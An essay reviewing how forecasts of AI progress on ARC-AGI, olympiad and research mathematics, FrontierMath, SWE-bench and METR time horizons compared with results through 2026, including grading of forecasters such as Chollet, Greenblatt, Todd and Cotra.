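ARC Prize later estimated that o3 cost about $26 per puzzle with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The more expensive setting used 172 times as much compute as the cheaper one and scored 12 points higher, so repeated sampling doesn't explain most of o3's lead over o1. But even the cheaper setting used a lot of test-time compute, about 335,000 tokens per puzzle.

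That comes to roughly 56,000 tokens per sample, which makes o3 a good test of LeCun's formula. For even half of the samples to be right, the formula would require an error rate of about one in 80,000 tokens. It is far more likely that o3 made mistakes and corrected them.

The comparison with GPT-4o isn't quite fair, because OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training to test, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped. Chollet had objected in June to training on millions of similar puzzles, while OpenAI used a few hundred. OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the o3 it released was a different version from the one tested.

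Whether Chollet's prediction was wrong depends on which setting of o3 counts. The model fell short of 80% at the setting that met the leaderboard's cost limit, but passed 80% at the expensive setting with almost six months to spare. Knoop was right that nobody would win the main prize in 2024, since the rules required an open solution that ran on little compute. His guess that the benchmark would last for years looks poor, because by December a large combination of low-compute entries could also score 81% on the private puzzles.

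In ARC Prize's report, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that people should update all their intuitions about AI capabilities. He also argued that o3 supported his theory, since GPT-4 could not have produced these scores with any amount of extra compute. His guess, which he described as speculation, was that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning while an evaluator model judges them, which would make it another kind of program search. He did not consider o3 to be artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can pick up any new skill efficiently. It still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

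Greenblatt, who had been much more optimistic, also underestimated the pace. In June he gave a 70% chance that three top engineers, given a year and $10 million of compute, could get GPT-4o to match typical online crowd workers for under $100 per puzzle. After o3 he called his forecasts reasonable but perhaps "a bit underconfident". He had lost play money betting on the question because he hadn't expected OpenAI to work on ARC-AGI specifically.

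ARC Prize expected o3 to score below 30% on its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had scored above 50%. ARC Prize replaced the grid puzzles with small interactive games in ARC-AGI-3.

### The reports of a pretraining wall

In November 2024, between the announcements of o1-preview and o3, several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, took the news as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns.

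The reports themselves made a narrower claim, which has held up fairly well. They also described the companies' move towards reasoning models and test-time compute. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and said it would be the company's last model that didn't reason before answering. When OpenAI announced o3, with its ARC-AGI scores and a large gain on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* described an industry beginning a new phase of progress as pretraining on internet text alone produced smaller gains. Even if every fact in the November reports was correct, a reader who concluded from them that AI progress was about to stall would have been wrong within six weeks.

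### Are reasoning models still language models?

Chollet and Kambhampati have much the same defence, which is that they were talking about plain language models and that o1 and o3 are something else. This has some merit, because both had said what was missing and had proposed adding search or verification. Nobody refuted the literal claim that a bigger GPT-4 wouldn't plan well or solve ARC-AGI, because the companies changed their method before anybody tested the old one at much larger scale.

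DeepSeek-R1 weakens the defence. It reasons well without a separate search program or evaluator running alongside it, and it differs from its base model by further training. (Whether such training adds ability or only brings out what the base model already has is disputed.) If further training is enough to make a system a different kind of system, people could learn very little from the claim that "language models can't plan" about the products that companies would build from language models a few months later. Forecasters needed to know how long the missing part would take to add. Chollet and Knoop answered that question publicly, and their answers were too pessimistic.

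Few people who made such predictions have gone back to grade them. Jessica Taylor, who collects and grades AI predictions each year, graded one of her own in *2025 in AI predictions*. In 2023 she considered a prompt asking for a sequence of exactly 20 words, with two places where a word appears twice in a row and two where a word appears three times in a row. She thought a model might solve that exact prompt by 2025, but that something similar and easy for humans would probably remain unsolved. She marked this false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, "especially from reasoning models". Reasoning models suit this task because they can write a draft, count the words and fix it, whereas a model that answers straight away has to get every word right as it goes.

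Her prediction was the only one about 2025 in the collection that turned out too low. Nine of the twelve she graded were too high, though she warned that people who publish short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. One forecaster had expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which a leading model scored 37.2%. Another had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025, but none did.

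## Forecasts about olympiad and research mathematics, 2022 to 2026

The forecaster who expected an AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 was unusual, because most people who published numerical forecasts about harder mathematics underestimated how fast AI would progress. An OpenAI system solved one of these problems in September 2026, about eight months after that forecast's deadline. In a December 2024 survey, the median forecast among AI researchers for such a solution was about 2054.

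### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters (generalists with proven records in forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives favoured both accuracy and persuasive reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's forecasts.

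By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
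| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Both groups expected much cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon dioxide captured from the air than the world had by 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

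Superforecasters gave the MMLU result an even lower probability than the MATH result. Since the 2022 record on MMLU came from better pretraining, they probably underestimated base models as well as what developers would add to them.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the extended trend. This comparison is weak evidence about how to forecast AI, though. It covers all 38 questions, and the rules did well partly because many of those questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

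### Bets on an olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two days and requires full proofs, so guessing the right number earns very little credit. No program can reliably grade a proof written in ordinary language.

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. Christiano had raised his estimate after looking through old papers, because almost mechanical methods can solve some olympiad problems and a program might get lucky with an easy set. He acknowledged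 that there was practically no trend to extrapolate.

A commenter with an olympiad silver medal pointed out that a geometry solver, a solver for certain equations and one easy combinatorics problem might be enough for gold in a good year. Both forecasters were thinking mainly about specialised programs, but the systems that reached gold were language models writing ordinary mathematical prose. Yudkowsky's forecast was better by only a factor of two, which is weak evidence about who understands AI.

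Forecasts of an AI gold medal at the International Math Olympiad rose as the 2025 contest approached. In July 2024, Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that software can check, helped solve four of that year's six problems. In early 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026, although that question required a public model. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% shortly before the contest.

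### The July 2025 systems

OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access. The company credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. This version had further reinforcement learning on long problems and worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Neither company disclosed how much compute it used, how many attempts ran in parallel, or how much of the improvement came from a better base model.

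In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considered the result a small step, based on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, the models solved five problems rated between 5 and 25, and no AI system solved the sixth, which was rated 50. In May, Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before.

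Publicly available models were also fairly close. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 32 solutions to each problem and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament. With four tries at this procedure, the model solved the problem rated 25 and earned substantial partial credit on two others. A UCLA professor then reported that the same model reached gold-medal performance with a scaffold and no further training. Nobody had independently verified this result when Epoch wrote, but if it is right, better elicitation took the model from a few problems to a gold medal.

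Epoch did see progress in reliability, since each system could submit only one proof per problem and all five proofs were complete. A model that can prove each of five problems 60% of the time gets all five right only about 8% of the time. At 95% per problem, that rises to 77%. Reinforcement learning and choosing well among parallel attempts can each produce such a gain without enabling the model to solve any new problem.

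Epoch's argument about what changed in July 2025 is convincing, but it doesn't vindicate the 2022 forecasts. If Epoch is right, most of the progress came from the reasoning models of the preceding year, which those forecasters hadn't anticipated either. Luck did affect the scoring, since an exam with two hard problems might have kept both systems below gold. The 2.3% forecast would then have looked sensible, even though the systems were just as good.

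### FrontierMath

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024, when few existing tests were still hard for the best models. Its main set has 300 problems with answers that a program can check. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), the problems can take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best models solved about 2%, even though Epoch let them run Python code and test their ideas. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist who looked at some of the problems, expected them to stay too hard for AI for at least several years.

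In December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. Tools can't explain that jump, because the earlier models had a code interpreter too. Reasoning training is a better explanation, although o1-preview already had some and still scored about 2% or less. OpenAI attributed o3's progress to much more reinforcement learning but didn't disclose its base model. Test-time compute probably mattered as well. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved only about 10% when Epoch tested it. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have gotten its higher score by using a stronger scaffold, more test-time compute or a different selection of problems.

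OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checks whether this access helped by comparing problems whose solutions OpenAI had with problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the withheld ones. On Tier 4, a harder set added in 2025, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

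Forecasters who had seen o3's score predicted the next year's progress well. The median forecast in one survey was 40% for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the actual result as 40.7%.

The forecasts for 2026 were much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect regular forecasts from more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was presumably even lower than his.

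Todd blames two mistakes. He couldn't tell in 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. The odds, meaning the ratio of problems solved to problems missed, make this easier to see. Between launch and the end of 2025 they went from 2:98 to 40:60, an increase of about 33 times in 14 months. At the same rate, the score nine months later would be about 86%. Adding percentage points at a constant rate would give only 64%. (Todd couldn't have done this calculation in August 2025, since it uses the score at the end of that year.)

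More attempts by the models of 2025 would not have been enough to reach 94%. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025 the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and that Epoch estimated less than 70% was within their reach. That suggests the models had to improve. But Digital Applied (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and that scores rose when Epoch corrected them in June 2026. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the main set. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57%. The match with the October figure may be a coincidence, and some errors may not have affected the answer. Still, part of the rise to 94% probably came from correcting the benchmark, and the panel was forecasting scores on the original version.

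Tier 4 gives a better idea of what test-time compute contributed. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro with web search and code execution solved 13% of the problems in one run and 17% in at least one of two runs. GPT-5.4 later solved 38% in at least one of ten runs. GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more compute per answer, solved 38% in a single run. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the Pro version works, but its extra compute seems to have helped about as much as ten attempts and a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answers. This comparison is rough because Tier 4 has only 48 problems. Search helped on at least one problem, which no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved it by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

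### Open problems

FrontierMath's problems have known answers, and many people expected AI to struggle more with unsolved ones. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025, though their question was easier because it also counted substantial help. They gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% by 2040.

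Todd put the probability at 7% by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted what happened. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had also taken the reports of a pretraining wall as confirmation of his views.

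In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems, each at least ten years old. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* lists a proof that non-sofic groups exist, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and an improvement to a bound on sphere packing that had stood since 1978. This might look like the work of a better model alone. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then proved the result about non-sofic groups in an ordinary chat window. For at least that problem, the older models had mainly lacked somebody to ask them. (The people who asked did know by then that a proof existed, which makes a problem much more attractive to try.)

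The ten successes were also selected from a larger set of attempts. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that Astra had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. The failures included the Millennium problems.

OpenAI solved one of those a few weeks later with a newer internal model. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the procedure. About 10,000 copies of the model worked at once as agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the web. The researchers gave groups different versions of the question, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers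 moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also had software collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents found a disproof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for this problem, or 13 million each, which is over 200 times what o3 used per sample on ARC-AGI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. It also stresses how much the proof draws on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid whose method had come close to producing such a breakdown. Test-time compute, tools, a scaffold and earlier human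 work all played a large part. The new model mattered too. OpenAI began the project because of a "step change" in the model's performance, and replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. The company hasn't disclosed whether the improvement came from a larger base model or more reinforcement learning, and it hasn't published a comparison in which Astra gets the same 10,000 agents.

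Forecasters also had to guess whether a company would spend millions of dollars on one mathematical question, and benchmark scores from 2024 gave them little evidence about that.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved even more abruptly. In August 2026 a research version of Claude failed to prove it, though Anthropic reported that the attempt had raised a proven lower bound, from 41.6% to 67.2%, on the share of a certain function's zeros that lie where the hypothesis places them all. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that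 it is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge published millions of lines of Lean code with it. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the code passed two independent checking programs. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much compute the proof took, or how the model that found it differed from the one that failed in August.

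## Forecasts about software and computer-use agents, 2023 to 2026

People at first expected too much of tools and scaffolds for software agents. About two weeks after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop. Within weeks, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub. Enthusiasts hoped it would do market research, write software or run a small business unsupervised. Hardly anyone attached a number or a date to these hopes, so they can't be scored, but they were plainly too high.

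### Why AutoGPT's loops failed

A user gave AutoGPT a role and a few goals. The program then prompted GPT-4 for its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command, such as a web search or a Python script. It ran the command, added the result to the prompt and prompted GPT-4 again. This could in principle continue until the job was done, but users found that AutoGPT repeated searches, lost track of finished steps and got sidetracked by subtasks. GPT-4's standard version could process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so earlier work soon dropped out of its context, and the model rarely detected that it was stuck. AutoGPT came close to the case in LeCun's argument where errors compound and nothing corrects them.

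The GAIA benchmark, which Grégoire Mialon and colleagues released in November 2023, has 466 questions that require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. On the easiest level, GPT-4 scored about 9% by itself and 14% inside AutoGPT. On the middle level, it scored 2.6% by itself and 0.4% inside AutoGPT. When people chose suitable plugins for GPT-4 by hand, it scored about 30% on the easiest level and 10% on the middle level. So the tools were useful, but GPT-4 was bad at deciding which one to use and when. A forecaster who held the ceiling assumption would have been roughly right about agents in 2023.

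### SWE-bench with the model held fixed

SWE-bench came out in October 2023 with 2,294 issues from 12 public Python projects. A system receives the text of an issue and the project's code, and must write a patch that passes tests it can't see. In the original set-up, a keyword search selected files and the model wrote its patch in a single pass. The best model, Claude 2, fixed 1.96% of the issues.

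SWE-agent, which many of the same researchers released in spring 2024, let the model explore the code, edit it and run it over many turns. With the same GPT-4 Turbo weights, the keyword-search set-up fixed 1.3% of the issues and SWE-agent fixed 12.5%, so the difference didn't come from the base model.

The researchers also separated the value of having a loop from the value of a good interface. On the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 2.7% with keyword search, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent's own commands. Those commands showed 100 lines of a file at a time and rejected edits that broke Python's syntax. Showing whole files instead cut the score to 12.7%, and accepting broken edits cut it to 15%. AutoGPT had a loop too, but SWE-agent's was built for one kind of task and caught some of the model's mistakes as they happened. (It also used far more test-time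 compute than a single patch does, so the interface doesn't deserve all the credit.)

### A forecast for low elicitation and one for high

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had checked for errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. They extrapolated models' ratings in head-to-head comparisons by release date, then estimated a benchmark score from each rating. For the start of 2026, they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% for the best agents.

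The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so the high forecast was 6 points too high. The SWE-bench team keeps a separate ranking for a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. Opus 4.5 scored about 74% on it, so the low forecast was 20 points too low. That scaffold isn't identical to the one behind the forecast, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

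Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between low and high elicitation, but it was about 6 or 7. The most likely reason is that developers had begun training models to use a command line and check their own work, so the models had learned much of what a good scaffold used to supply. The researchers had warned that their method left out recent advances in test-time compute and might be too conservative, and their low-elicitation forecast was.

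### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran a public survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and 421 people answered at least part of it. They weren't typical, as most came through the site's newsletter and social media. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

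| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a reference solution by human experts scores 1. The result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, so the true best score may have been higher.

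OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks into the survey, so comparing forecasts from before and after shows how much one reasoning model changed people's minds. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was roughly 11% before the announcement, about 30 points too low, and roughly 51% afterwards, about 10 points too high. The near-perfect overall median of 40% came from combining the two groups. Forecasts on RE-Bench also rose after the announcement.

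The early answers are more informative because the respondents expected AI to advance quickly and o1-preview had already been out for more than two months. Even so, their typical forecast for the end of 2025 was below what o3 scored in December 2024. They seem to have treated reasoning training as a modest improvement until they saw how high a model trained this way could score.

The SWE-bench question depended on the rules for test-time compute. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* doesn't count that score because it was the best of five attempts. An engineer fixing a real bug has no hidden tests to identify the best attempt. Respondents who started from 71.7% were starting too high, though others started from 55% because the organisers didn't update the figure until some weeks in. Some reasonably argued that scores rise quickly once they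 reach the steep part of the curve, and that companies were tuning their models for this benchmark. But all the models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the issues at least once, so 88% in a single run would be hard to reach.

Respondents' least accurate forecast was for Cybench, a hacking test. They were shown a starting score of 35% and predicted a 27-point rise, to 62%. The organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, so the outdated baseline may account for half the error. Some respondents thought companies would not publicise high scores on such a test, and others said only that the tasks were hard.

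On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters expected models to struggle because the tasks seemed to need good vision, but many of the tasks can be done from a command line without looking at the screen. This is probably the clearest case in the survey of people underestimating a tool, since they judged the model by a skill it could partly avoid using. The score is hard to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 72.6% for that model on the newer OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, at about 75 minutes per task.

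When scores are converted to odds, as Todd recommended for FrontierMath, the odds of solving a task rose about 8-fold during the year on both Cybench and OSWorld. Forecasters had predicted a 3-fold rise on Cybench and a rise of less than 5-fold on OSWorld. They had predicted the largest rise, 6-fold, on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that companies advertised, but the odds there rose only 3.5-fold.

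The remaining questions covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models, and the wider world.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk rises from low to medium | 60% likely | Yes |
| Model autonomy risk rises from low to medium | 65% likely | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% likely | Yes |
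| Persuasion risk rises from medium to high | 40% likely | Void: OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

After OpenAI rewrote its risk framework in April 2025, AI Digest at first expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. Epoch AI later graded it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. The revenue forecast also used an old baseline of $4.7 billion, when actual annual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion.

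Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. These ranges contained the answer 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 76.5% on FrontierMath, 70% on Cybench and 57.7% on revenue. The benchmark ranges were respectably calibrated, and much better than the Hypermind crowd's on MATH in 2022. The two groups differed in many ways, but one difference is that these respondents had two to four months of evidence about reasoning models, which nobody had in 2021.

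### Time horizons

Benchmarks such as these fill up within a year or two, so forecasters increasingly use the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

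P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two values imply a *β* of about 0.8, and a success rate of about one in four on tasks that take a person eight hours.

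The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works on it. It also doesn't separate tasks a model always fails from tasks it sometimes solves, which matters for repeated sampling. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. With a perfect verifier and many more attempts, it would solve the inconsistent third and perhaps few others.

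Ryan Greenblatt, whose program search had beaten expectations on ARC-AGI, overestimated how fast time horizons would grow. Early in 2025 he had thought it plausible, but had not firmly predicted, that companies would scale up reinforcement learning enough for horizons to reach eight hours by August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he acknowledged that this hadn't happened. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but much of that could have been a single jump when o3 arrived. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected horizons to double around every 170 days after that.

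That correction went too far. If time horizons had doubled every 170 days starting from GPT-5, they would have reached eight hours in June 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

The same model undermined a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey and had since joined METR. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress had looked faster. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would pass 100 hours.

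She didn't treat the 12-hour estimate as precise, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, and it seemed implausible to her that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

METR soon warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and in November 2026 it published results with longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling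 about every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, though the result is at the edge of her range. Her March guess now looks too high, because 100 hours is more than one doubling away. Greenblatt's 170-day trend would have given about 16 hours by that November. These comparisons are rough because the task suite changed in between. Still, both forecasters overcorrected in opposite directions after a surprise, within seven months of each other.

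A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had already put growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It attributed the increase to reinforcement learning and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of compute. By November 2026, growth had shown no sign of slowing.

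### How far to trust the horizons

Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size could explain the gap between an expected 24 hours and a measured 40, but not the gap between an expected eight hours and a measured two and a quarter.

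Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fitted a straight line through models with time horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range would have mistaken an easy part of the scale for fast progress.

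The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks represent useful work. METR uses self-contained tasks that software can grade, which also suit RLVR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Forecasters can therefore underestimate benchmark horizons and overestimate useful work in the same year.

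### AI 2027's early predictions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress through the end of 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in their scenario. In July 2026 they raised that estimate to about 75% based on newer data.

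AI 2027's largest benchmark error was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. Pimpale and colleagues' high forecast and the AI Digest median were also too high. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in the AI 2027 scenario.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which predicted curve is used. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, and actual progress on METR's 80% horizon was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasting model that the forecasters had meant to plot. The published graph predicted an 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's horizon in August of that year was 25 minutes.

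In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario said. By November that had changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR report that found a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, and puts this several months ahead of the scenario. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about 1.3 to 3 times as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, which is a wide range.

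### How much the scaffold matters now

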